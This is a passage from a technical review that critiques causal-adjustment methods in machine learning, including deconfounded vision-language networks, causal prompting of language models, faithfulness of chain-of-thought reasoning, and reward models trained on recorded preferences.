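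Cornille and colleagues show that the two calculations can still match, apart from scaling factors, under two assumptions that neither original paper states:

- The averaged vector must be different for every combination of objects, so that the network can tell the combinations apart.
- The confounders must be independent of one another.

The second assumption seems stronger than necessary. If the network represents a scene by adding up one vector per object, the average of that sum depends only on how common each object is, even if the objects tend to appear together. Dependence causes a problem at an earlier step, where confounders that occur together can make the scores vary more, which increases the error of the geometric-mean shortcut. Neither assumption corrects for the missing X in DeVLBERT.

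They then looked at how the two networks had been trained. DeVLBERT had trained for 24 epochs (passes through the training data), and for the last 12 its designers raised the share of image regions it had to fill in from 15% to 30%. ViLBERT had trained for 10 epochs, at 15% throughout. When adapting the networks to each task, Zhang and colleagues also kept the version of DeVLBERT that did best on validation data, while ViLBERT's score came from the last version. *Taking automatic deconfounding for out-of-distribution performance under the loop*, a blog post by Cornille, explains that earlier work had copied the baseline's published results without retraining it.

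Cornille and colleagues trained both networks for 24 epochs with identical settings, five times each. They also trained two variants of DeVLBERT once each. One leaves out the weights P(z), which are supposed to do the deconfounding. The other replaces them with the frequency of z among examples that contain the object or word being predicted, which makes them closer to the P(z | x) of an observational predictor. The table shows how often each network ranked the right photograph first, with and without training for that task, and how often it answered questions correctly:

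| Network | Retrieval | Retrieval, no further training | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVLBERT, as published | 61.6 | 36.0 | 71.1 |
| ViLBERT, as published | 58.2 | 31.9 | 70.6 |
| DeVLBERT, equal training | 61.1 ± 1.0 | 35.2 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 0.1 |
| ViLBERT, equal training | 62.1 ± 0.6 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 0.4 |
| DeVLBERT without P(z) | 61.1 | 34.1 | 70.8 |
| DeVLBERT with dependent weights | 63.7 | 32.4 | 70.3 |

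DeVLBERT's lead of 3.4 points over ViLBERT in retrieval became a deficit of about one point. Almost all of the change came from ViLBERT, which gained 3.9 points from the longer training. DeVLBERT did slightly worse than its published result, possibly because some links to the training images had expired, leaving 2.9 million examples.

Cornille and colleagues conclude that the reported improvement may be mainly due to differences in training. That is convincing for retrieval, but DeVLBERT still had a higher average on the other two tasks, retrieval without further training and question answering. Its one-point lead in retrieval without further training is within the variation between runs. Its 0.6-point lead in question answering is about three times the standard error, so the dictionaries may have helped a little there.

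The variants test whether any such benefit comes from deconfounding. Making the weights less like the back-door formula did not consistently reduce performance. The variant with dependent weights had the best retrieval score but the worst scores in the other two columns among models with equal training. One run of each variant is not enough to explain this pattern. Cornille and colleagues suggest that the dictionary acts as regularisation, because it pushes each representation toward the average for its class.

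### Whether attention finds confounders

The same paper tested whether the entries DeVLBERT selects are causes. The network predicts a word or object from that item's own vector, so X and Y are the same item, and a "confounder" of an item with itself is a cause of that item. The test therefore measured whether the attention weights favour causes of an object over its effects and objects that merely appear with it.

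The ideal evidence would come from adding objects to real scenes and observing what else appears. Because researchers can't do this with objects such as rain clouds, Cornille and colleagues asked people to imagine it. From 2.56 million possible pairs of object classes, they chose 1,000 with strong correlations. Five crowdworkers judged whether the first object in each pair causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. At least four of the five agreed on 595 pairs. For example, they judged that a shirt causes a sleeve to be present, and that some third factor links faces and trees.

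The researchers ranked the labelled candidates for each object by attention weight and scored the ranking by mean average precision, which is 1 if every cause ranks above every other candidate. A random ranking scored about 0.7:

| Network | Score | Difference from random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DeVLBERT, equal training | 0.81 ± 0.03 | +0.10 |
| DeVLBERT without P(z) | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| DeVLBERT, version released by its designers | 0.68 | −0.02 |
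| DeVLBERT with dependent weights | 0.65 | −0.05 |

Better rankings did not correspond to better performance. The released version was worse than random at finding causes, but it had the highest score of all the networks, 37.4%, for retrieval without further training.

The attention weights look even less causal. In the released version, "butter knife" received 94% of the attention on average when the network was predicting a man, 96% for a building and 95% for a tree. The retrained networks spread their attention more widely, but in the best of them "key" was still the top-ranked cause of men, women, walls and hair. The weights seem to depend mostly on the dictionary entry and hardly at all on the object it is supposed to explain. This may also account for the scores above 0.7. A network that always gives more weight to "man" than to "sleeve" would do well on pairs of wholes and parts without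 learning anything about a particular pair.

**Limits of observational data.** Statistics alone cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, and no improvement to the attention mechanism would change that. Suppose that skis, snow and gloves appear in a collection of holiday photographs with the same frequencies as umbrellas, rain and puddles in the shopkeeper's diary. If snow leads people to bring both skis and gloves, snow is a confounder, and adding skis leaves the chance of gloves at 50%. But if people who own skis travel to the snow and put on gloves when they get there, snow is a mediator, and adding skis raises the chance of gloves to 74%. The photographs would show the same frequencies in both cases, so a network trained on them cannot tell which case is true.

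Causal graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data can often narrow the possibilities to one such class. A collider, for instance, is recognisable because its two causes are unrelated until we adjust for it. Choosing a graph within that class takes other information, and Cornille and colleagues describe two sources that researchers have used. One is data from several settings in which some of the causal mechanisms have changed, which can partly replace experiments. The other is a classifier trained on simulated data with known causes, which is useful only if real images resemble the simulations.

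Wang and colleagues tried using such a classifier to keep colliders out of the adjustment. They discarded the training examples in which it detected a strong collider. This raised the captioning score from 131.5 to 131.6 and did not change the question-answering score. They caution that the classifier may be unreliable on real image features.

### Attention as front-door adjustment

If the confounders are unknown, the front-door formula may look more suitable, because it does not require a list of them. In *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a network component based on this formula. X is the input, such as an image and a question about it, and Y is the answer or caption. The mediator M is what the network's attention selects from the input, such as the image region showing a carriage.

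Yang and colleagues describe ordinary attention as computing Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m), which lacks the front-door formula's average over other inputs x'. Their component adds that average in four steps:

1. Ordinary attention forms a weighted average of the features in the current input, which stands for the sum over m.
2. K-means clustering of the features of the whole training set supplies a dictionary of typical features, 500 or 1,000 in the experiments.
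3. A second attention step forms a weighted average of the dictionary entries, which stands for the sum over x'.
4. The network joins the two averages and makes one prediction, using the geometric-mean shortcut for both sums.

The third step departs from the front-door formula, in which the weights P(x') do not depend on the current input, so the average should be the same for every image. The supplement to the paper acknowledges this but still uses the current input as the query, because without one the result would be a single fixed vector. But the shortcut requires a fixed vector. With a query, the weights depend on x, so the second average no longer represents an input chosen independently of the current one. Training also adjusts the dictionary entries, so they may stop resembling anything in the training set.

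The paper's causal graphs also conflict with each other. In the graph that Yang and colleagues use to introduce the problem, a confounder affects both the image and the objects that the network detects in it. This opens a back-door path from X to M, which the front-door criterion forbids. The graph they use to derive the formula omits the arrow from the confounder to the objects.

Other systems use similar mediators. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) uses a new representation of the image, intended to group its features into finer clusters. *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) trains agents to follow spoken or written directions through a building. It uses back-door adjustment for confounders that the designers can identify and front-door adjustment for the rest, with separate dictionaries for what the agent sees, its instructions and its history.

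### Mediators computed from the input

The front-door formula needs P(y | x', m) for every combination of an input x' and a mediator value m that the current input can produce. In Pearl's smoking data, some non-smokers must therefore have tar. For an image network, some photographs must produce the same mediator values as other photographs.

If the network computes M from X without randomness, each photograph occurs with only one value of M. Suppose attention produces the vector m for a photograph x of a carriage and a different vector for a photograph x' of a rider. The front-door formula requires the distribution of captions people would give x' if its mediator were m. The data contain no such case, and more photographs would not supply one, so the network can only extrapolate when it returns a number for that pair.

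We could restrict the average to photographs that do produce m. The weights then become P(x' | m), and the result is

Σ_x' P(y | x') P(x' | m) = P(y | m)

This is an observational predictor based on the selected features, and it is what Yang and colleagues set out to replace.

The network passes on a weighted average of the regions, which is the same every time for a given input. The attention weights are therefore not probabilities of selecting each region, even though they add up to 1. Even if the network did pick a region at random, it could only pick from the current photograph, so it could not pick a region showing a carriage when the photograph has none.

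Adding random noise to the mediator would satisfy positivity and expose a deeper problem. People wrote the training captions by looking at the photographs, so the network's mediator had no influence on them. Once we know which photograph x' someone captioned, the noisy mediator tells us nothing more about the caption, and P(y | x', m) equals P(y | x'). The front-door formula then becomes

Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | x') P(x') = P(y)

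If 5% of all captions contain the word "riding", a correct calculation of the front-door formula would give 5% for every photograph, whether or not it shows a horse. A network that captions photographs well therefore cannot be computing this formula. The first front-door condition fails here because the photograph affects the caption through what the annotator sees, not through M.

Y could instead be defined as the caption the network produces, which M does influence. There would then be no confounding to remove, because whoever runs the network chooses its input. Feeding it a photograph is already an intervention, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x).

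*ViD* (2026) is a method for reducing gender bias in vision-language models. It masks selected attention connections and treats each masked connection as a deleted arrow in a causal graph. Masking intervenes on the network and can measure how much a connection contributes to the output, but it does not delete an arrow in the process that produced the training data. The remaining weights still reflect any confounding in that data.

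A front-door adjustment on images would need a separately measured mediator that affected the recorded outcome. For captions, one candidate is where annotators looked, recorded with an eye tracker. Two people may look at different things in the same photograph, so the mediator would vary for a given x, although neither can look at an object that is not in the picture. The analyst would also have to argue that nothing else about the annotators affected both where they looked and what they wrote.

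### The evidence for better predictions

The added components may still improve predictions for other reasons. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which the designers changed little else. Wang and colleagues used the same settings and random seeds in the captioning and question-answering systems for each set of features. Features from VC R-CNN raised the captioning score by 3.0 points in both systems tested, compared with features from ordinary prediction of nearby objects. The share of captions that mention an object missing from the photograph fell from 11.2% to 10.3% in one system and from 10.4% to 8.8% in the other.

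The features did not have to be trained on the same photographs as the captioning system to improve its captions. Features learned from Open Images, a much larger collection, gave nearly the same captioning scores as those from MS-COCO. Question answering improved less, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

Yang and colleagues report improvements on measures chosen to reveal bias. The table shows percentages for two captioning systems without and with causal attention:

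| Measure | Up-Down | Up-Down, causal attention | Transformer | Transformer, causal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a missing object | 13.5 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Gender words correct | 77 | 85 | 82 | 92 |
| Attribute words correct | 41 | 51 | 47 | 56 |
| Action words correct | 52 | 60 | 55 | 64 |

They also added the component to LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, and compared it with a baseline built from LXMERT's released code and trained on the same data. Accuracy rose by 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 points on three tests. The 0.9-point gain was on a question-answering test where Cornille and colleagues' retrained networks varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

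But the baselines in these experiments lack the entire dictionary, along with its attention step and extra parameters. To show that deconfounding causes the improvement, a baseline would have to keep those parts and remove only what makes them an adjustment, as Cornille and colleagues did with P(z). Yang and colleagues came close in one test, where they started the dictionary from random values instead of clustered features and still got 1.3 of the 3.2 points gained in captioning. Part of the improvement therefore does not depend on starting from a sample of other inputs.

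The test data are a further limitation. Interventional predictors should help most when the link between confounder and outcome changes, yet the captioning tests used photographs from the same collection as the training data. Zhang and colleagues did use a different source, training on captions extracted from web pages and testing on captions that people wrote for the purpose, but nobody measured which correlations differed between the two. Cornille and colleagues recommend test sets where particular object classes are known to have different correlations. The X-ray experiments with two hospitals had this design, and the adjusted networks clearly did better in them.

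*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents another attention method, which has the largest reported gain on data unlike the training data. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction*, credit it with a 23% improvement in accuracy over standard attention on such data. They use its attention module in their system, ADPC, which classifies people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease.

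ADPC takes a brain scan and a language model's summary of the patient's clinical records. One part of the network combines the two into a mediator, and another combines them into the features that serve as X. The mediator is therefore a function of the same inputs as X, and positivity fails as it does for photographs. ADPC departs further from the front-door formula than Yang and colleagues' component does. In its equations, the average over x' is an attention step over the current patient's own features, so the calculation uses no data from other patients.

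ADPC's reported accuracy is high, but its comparisons with earlier systems are unequal. On one database, ADPC reached 80.7%, compared with 72.0% for the best earlier system. The earlier figure came from a different selection of patients, 30% of whom were healthy, compared with half of ADPC's. On the other database, ADPC scored 75.7% and the earlier system 67.6%. ADPC had an advantage there unrelated to causal adjustment, because Jin and colleagues trained it on that database, which they describe as an external test for the earlier systems.

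The paper's only internal comparison removes the mediator module and the front-door step together. Accuracy falls from 75.7% to 72.2% in the results table, but the text reports a drop of 2.7 points. With a test set of about 240 people, 3.5 points is a difference of eight or nine patients, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Because the comparison removes both parts at once, the drop could come from losing a module that combines scans with text. An equal-training comparison like the one Cornille and colleagues published three years earlier would have required retraining the earlier systems on the same patients and replacing the front-door step with an ordinary attention layer of the same size.

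## Language model prompting with written reasoning as the mediator

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text has an advantage as a mediator over the attention features of an image network, because experimenters can replace it and see whether the answer changes. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses written reasoning to apply the front-door formula to question answering. X is the prompt, made up of a question and a few worked examples called demonstrations. M is the model's written reasoning, Y is its answer, and U is the bias it learned from its training text. For example, a model trained on many product reviews may infer a customer's opinion of a laptop's keyboard from praise for its screen.

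In Zhang and colleagues' causal graph, U affects the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. They make this simplification because, they argue, models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. In an appendix, they concede that U may affect the reasoning and that further confounders may affect the other links in the graph.

### Sampling and revising the reasoning

Under these assumptions, P(m | do(x)) equals P(m | x). There are too many possible texts to list, so the program samples 40 for each prompt. A small language model, BERT, turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into eight groups. The text nearest each group's centre represents the group, and the group's share of the 40 texts serves as that text's probability.

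For P(y | do(m)), the formula averages P(y | x', m) over other prompts x'. Zhang and colleagues cite the geometric-mean approximation used in image networks and replace the average with one new prompt per text. This prompt keeps the question and adds one to three demonstrations whose mistaken reasoning resembles m. Each demonstration shows the mistaken reasoning and a corrected version, and the prompt asks the model to improve m and reach the correct answer. The model does this ten times, and each answer's final score is

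Σ_k (group k's share of the 40 texts) × (share of text k's revisions that give this answer)

This departs from the front-door formula, in which the weights P(x') do not depend on m. Choosing the demonstrations at random is closer to the formula, but it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 86.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 62.8% to 53.0% on MATH, a harder set.

In one of the paper's examples, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000, which should rise by 2.5%, or gadgets for $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The largest possible profit is $125. Of the 40 sampled texts, 19 gave $96 and 18 gave $125, so a simple vote picks the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gives $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.173.

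The clustering caused this reversal. Six of the eight representative texts concluded $125 before they were revised, and their groups contained 33 of the 40 samples. Only 18 samples had given that answer, so at least 15 samples in those groups had given a different one. Weighting the representatives' original answers by group size would have given $125 a score of 0.825, so the revisions lowered its score. The clusters misrepresented the sampled reasoning, although the error favoured the right answer here.

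In the other published example, the model has to name the husband of a member of the Walton family. The correct answer, "Sam Walton", has the highest score, 0.32. But "John" and "John Walton" refer to the same man and have a combined score of 0.485. They lose only because the program counts them as different answers.

### Tasks, baselines and gains

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining facts from several documents. Three language tasks ask about the sentiment toward one aspect of a product, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether evidence supports a claim. The strongest baseline, self-consistency, samples 40 reasoning texts and takes the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3:

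| Task | One reasoning text | Vote over 40 texts | Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 40.4 | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| HotpotQA | 48.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| MuSiQue | 38.9 | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Sentiment | 71.6 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| Inference between sentences | 64.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Fact checking | 81.8 | 83.9 | 86.7 |

The best evidence of reduced bias comes from test items designed to defeat shortcuts, for example by reversing a reviewer's opinion of aspects of a product other than the one being judged. On these items, Causal Prompting raised Llama 3's sentiment accuracy from voting's 73.5% to 78.7%, while accuracy on the original items fell from 80.6% to 79.8%. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 42.6% to 64.7% on the altered items and fell from 75.2% to 73.0% on the originals. The text classifiers that adjusted for gender showed a similar trade-off. In the other two language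 tasks, Llama 3 improved on both kinds of item.

### Conditioning on the supplied documents

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, argue that the front-door conditions fail when a question comes with documents. In their graph, the documents affect both the question X and the reasoning M, which opens a back-door path between them. Their method, CFD-Prompting, uses conditional front-door adjustment, with the documents as the measured common cause Z.

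They then drop the formula's sum over other prompts x' on the grounds that the question is fixed and "we do not perform any intervention over Q", where Q is their letter for X. What remains is

Σ_z P(z) Σ_m P(m | x, z) P(y | x, m, z) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z)

This is the back-door formula with the documents as the adjustment set, and it does not adjust for the hidden confounder U. In Pearl's smoking data, dropping the same sum changes the predicted cancer rate if everyone smoked from 54.75% to the observed 14.75%.

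To estimate the remaining terms, the program picks the five names or other entities in the documents that matter most to the question. It creates five altered versions of the documents, each with four of the entities replaced, and samples new reasoning for each version. It uses the share of new texts that resemble the original reasoning as P(m | x, z). Among those texts, it uses the share whose answer differs from the original as P(y | x, m, z). If the original answer appears in two of ten such texts, the program uses 0.8 for this term, although the estimated probability of that answer is 0.2.

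The score thus favours answers that change when the documents change. That is a reasonable way to check whether the model is using the documents rather than recalling something from training, but it is not the quantity in the formula. CFD-Prompting nevertheless had the highest average share of exactly correct answers across four datasets:

| Model | Vote | Causal Prompting | CFD-Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
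| Llama 2 | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 | 36.3% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 46.3% | 48.4% |

When Zhao and colleagues added irrelevant content to the documents for science questions, CFD-Prompting lost 0.8 points and voting lost 4.1.

They also retested Causal Prompting. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, its lead over voting was only 0.1 points, compared with 16.6 in the original paper. Voting scored 51.0% instead of 41.6%, and Causal Prompting scored 51.1% instead of 58.2%. With Llama 3, its lead on HotpotQA was still 6.4 points.

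*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called ACPS. A small classifier selects the standard formula for arithmetic and the conditional formula for questions that combine several pieces of information. For questions of common sense or fact, the choice depends on whether documents are available. ACPS also replaces full sentences of reasoning with short notes, so the model generates less text.

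ACPS also drops the sum over x' and leaves the documents unchanged, so the average over z has only one term. The calculation reduces to P(y | x, z), the ordinary probability of the answer given the question and documents. The two formulas therefore give the same procedure, except for the documents in the prompt.

With Llama 3.1, ACPS scored higher than Causal Prompting on all seven datasets, by 10 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 4.1 points on the others. With GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting scored higher on GSM8K (84.2% against 81.5%) and on a test of common sense (78.0% against 74.9%). The two tied on MATH, and ACPS scored higher on the other four.

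### Prompts as interventions

Sending a prompt to a model with fixed weights is an intervention on the prompt X. The answer depends on the prompt, the weights and the random numbers used in sampling. A back-door path would require something that varies and affects both the prompt and the answer. Bias from training is stored in the weights, which are the same for every prompt and so cannot create an association between prompt and answer. P(y | do(x)) therefore equals P(y | x) for the running model. If a prompt leads the model to a biased answer, that is a real effect of the prompt on that model.

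Voting therefore already uses samples from the interventional distribution, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as converting the P(y | x) obtained by voting into P(y | do(x)). The merchant example suggests that their method instead makes the estimate of the prompt's effect worse, even though it improves the final answer. The 40 samples give $125 an estimated probability of 45%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, while Causal Prompting gives it 75.5%.

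A back-door path could exist in usage records. Suppose paying subscribers get a larger model and also ask harder questions. Subscription affects both the prompt and the answer, so an analyst who compares prompts in the records would have to adjust for it. The experiments described here avoid this problem because the researchers chose the prompts and tested each model separately.

Zhang and colleagues also describe U as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. But the model computes this U from the prompt, so the arrow runs from X to U. U is therefore a second mediator, which violates the front-door condition that M carries the whole effect of X.

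The causal question behind these prompting methods may be about the training data, namely what answer would have followed if someone had set the wording of a text independently of its writer's opinions and circumstances. In product reviews, a customer's general mood affects both the praise for the screen and the opinion of the keyboard. A model trained on such reviews learns an observational predictor and makes mistakes when a customer likes one but not the other. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) also attributes the problem to training, stating that training data alone cannot separate spurious correlations from causal ones.

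An analyst could use the front-door formula to answer this question if the training texts included the reasoning behind each answer and that reasoning met the front-door conditions. The trained model could then estimate P(m | x) and P(y | x', m), but the analyst would still have to average over x'. Causal Prompting replaces this averaging step, and the other two methods omit it.

### Effects that bypass the written reasoning

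A language model has access to the prompt when it generates the answer, so the prompt can affect the answer directly. Researchers can measure this by changing either the prompt or the reasoning while keeping the other fixed. They can combine any prompt with any reasoning, so positivity is not an obstacle, and they do not need an adjustment formula to interpret the results.

If the reasoning carried the whole effect, the front-door formula would add nothing to voting. With no confounding in the running model, P(y | x', m) would then be the same for every x', and the formula would return P(y | x), the distribution that voting samples from.

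Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' reasoning with random reasoning. In a separate test, they kept the reasoning and added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Own reasoning | Random reasoning | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
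| GSM8K | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Nine-digit addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |

The multiplication results fit the front-door graph. On GSM8K, GPT-4 hardly needed the written reasoning, and the hint also affected the answer directly. GPT-3.5, one of the models used to test Causal Prompting, lost 98% of its accuracy on GSM8K when given random reasoning, but only 8% on a test of logical reading comprehension.

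Fu and colleagues looked for cases where changing the reasoning significantly affects the answer but adding a misleading hint to the prompt does not. They found this pattern in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task for ordinary models, and in 19 of 30 for models trained to reason at length. Even these combinations may not meet the condition exactly, because an effect can be too small to detect and a misleading hint is only one way for a prompt to influence the answer.

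In models trained to reason at length, much of the text may come after the answer is settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. One Gemma model often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

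Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before that point, and in 95% if the changes came after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. So the earlier reasoning strongly affected the answer. But they had excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, where the prompt's direct effect is most obvious.

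In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the networks' internal states at the positions of the reasoning text with states from a run without reasoning. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from replacing states elsewhere. On an index from 0 to 1, the average effect specific to the reasoning was between 0 and 0.12 across 11 mostly small models. The effect tended to be stronger for arithmetic problems that required more steps. They point out that a low score does not prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because earlier layers may already have copied the information to other positions.

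Changing a single step can also understate the importance of the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can often recover the right answer from the remaining steps even after an important one is removed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) accounts for the surrounding text by altering numbers in a step both with the earlier steps intact and with those steps altered too.

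A bias can also affect the reasoning without being stated in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that hints the model never mentioned had subtle, cumulative effects on its reasoning, which persisted after the researchers removed the hints. This is a problem for the claim that bias enters only at the last step. Front-door adjustment would not remove such a bias, because the formula counts everything that passes from X through M as part of X's effect.

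Recent models can also solve increasingly hard problems without any visible reasoning, which makes it less plausible that written reasoning carries the whole effect.

### Accuracy at equal cost

The prompting methods could still improve accuracy without estimating a causal effect. In the main comparison, Causal Prompting could generate up to 120 texts per question (40 initial texts and 80 revisions), while voting used 40. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the methods with equal compute on Llama 3, giving voting up to 100 samples. Voting levelled off while Causal Prompting kept improving, so extra votes do not explain the whole gain.

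The choice of threshold gave Causal Prompting another advantage. The program revises the reasoning only if the most common answer's share of the votes falls below a threshold, and the paper reports results with the best threshold for each model and dataset. A threshold of zero is the same as voting, so choosing the best threshold after seeing the scores makes it hard to do worse than voting. When the program revised every item, accuracy on the language tasks dropped significantly. Zhang and colleagues explain that their demonstrations usually change a label to its opposite, which can lead the model to reverse a correct answer.

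The demonstrations also give the model examples of corrected mistakes, which the voting baseline lacks. One variant gives an idea of how much the revisions contribute. It revises eight randomly chosen texts and weights them equally, without clustering:

| Task | Vote over 40 texts | Revisions without clustering | Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| MATH | 56.6% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
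| HotpotQA | 52.7% | 56.4% | 58.5% |
| MuSiQue | 41.4% | 47.1% | 48.1% |

Revisions alone account for most of the gain on the two tasks with documents, about a third of it on GSM8K, and almost none on MATH. Clustering adds the rest, possibly by reweighting the answers, as it did in the merchant example. A direct test would compare this method with voting over revised answers, using the same corrected examples and the same total compute.

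Zhao and colleagues do not report a comparison with voting at equal compute. Li and colleagues compare ACPS with Causal Prompting under the same limits on text length, but leave out voting. ACPS uses relatively little compute, with nine initial texts and twelve final answers per question, so it may well be efficient.

However, some of its published results are hard to trust. Voting with Llama 3.1 scored 30.8% on GSM8K, below the 38.1% for a single reasoning text and far below the 82.4% that Zhang and colleagues obtained by voting with Llama 3. For GPT-3.5 on MuSiQue, the results table lists 77.0% exact matches for ACPS but an F1 score of 67.2%. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of answers, because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words and every exact match scores 100%.

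## Reward models trained on recorded preferences

Voting is one way to choose among answers that a language model has sampled. Another is to score each answer with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices which responses they prefer. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick one. The network gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores to the choices:

P(first response preferred) = σ(r(prompt, first) − r(prompt, second))

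Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so an option that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. So far this is ordinary supervised learning, and it produces an observational predictor of human judgements.

Developers then use the scores to select responses or to train a language model to write responses that score highly. Either use changes the distribution of responses that the reward model has to judge. Training usually includes a penalty for departing from the original language model, and the best possible result under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

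(original probability) × exp(r / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose that 10% of the original model's answers are overconfident, and that the reward model mistakenly gives these answers 2 extra points. With β = 0.5, their weight grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and they make up 86% of the answers after training. An error that affected a tenth of the recorded responses now affects most of the new ones.

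### Prompts and responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference data in causal terms. The treatment X is a prompt and its two responses, and the outcome Y is the rater's choice. Each rater would make some choice for every possible X, but the data contain only the choice for the texts that the rater saw. P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)) under the assumptions of consistency, positivity and no confounding. Positivity must hold for every combination of prompt and responses, and no confounding means that the choices raters would make are independent of which texts they get.

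Even then, the data identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to both rewards leaves the choice unchanged.

The assumption of no confounding concerns who judges which texts. It can fail when users choose between answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which is a common way to collect preferences. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer answers full of technical detail.

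Suppose half the users are experts, and 80% of the experts' prompts are technical, compared with 20% of other users' prompts. Experts choose the more technical answer 90% of the time and other users 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. The technical answer then wins 78% of the recorded comparisons for technical prompts and 42% for everyday ones. If prompts were assigned to users at random, it would win 60% for both types. The back-door formula gives the same 60% if the data record each user's expertise.

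If the same kinds of people keep asking the same kinds of questions, 78% is the right prediction for a technical prompt, because the prompt is evidence about who is asking. The assistant controls only the response. If the language model wrote both recorded responses from the prompt alone, the user affected them only through the prompt, so the comparison is not confounded for a given prompt. The adjustment matters when the link between people and prompts changes. If a hospital gives the assistant to its patients, for example, most technical questions may come from people without medical training. The developer then needs the separate rates of 90% and 30% and the new mix of users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend estimating preferences for each kind of user.

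Logs of user behaviour have the additional problem that users don't always act on responses they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on actions such as copying an answer. People often copy factual answers that they like, but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation. Its method, ImplicitRM, therefore models the probability of a copy as the probability that the user likes the response times the probability that the user would act on it. But only the product can be estimated from the logs. If 4% of users copy a reply, it could be that 80% like it and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. Distinguishing these cases requires further assumptions about how liking and acting depend on the text. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has already estimated these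 probabilities correctly, and the experiments use simulated actions.

### Positivity in the features of a text

No dataset could contain every combination of prompt and responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity with two assumptions. The first is that a limited set of features, such as the type of task, correctness and length, determines the rewards. The second, which they call latent positivity, is that every combination of these features is possible. A model can then predict the choice between two new responses from recorded pairs with the same features. As with the covariates of whole documents, a longer list of features makes the first assumption more plausible but the second less so, because some combinations, such as a complete but short answer, are rare.

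Their first experiment varied how closely two features went together. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. The experimenters defined the reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and computed the preferred response from that. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs without showing them the scores. One test set had the same correlation between the features as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which each response was better on one feature:

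| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only pairs with conflicting features show how much each feature counts. If the differences in score were normally distributed, such pairs would make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. The gap between the columns is already 4.8 points at a correlation of 0, so part of it has another cause. Conflicting features partly cancel out, so the two rewards are closer together and the choice is harder to predict. All combinations still occur in these data, so a larger dataset would help.

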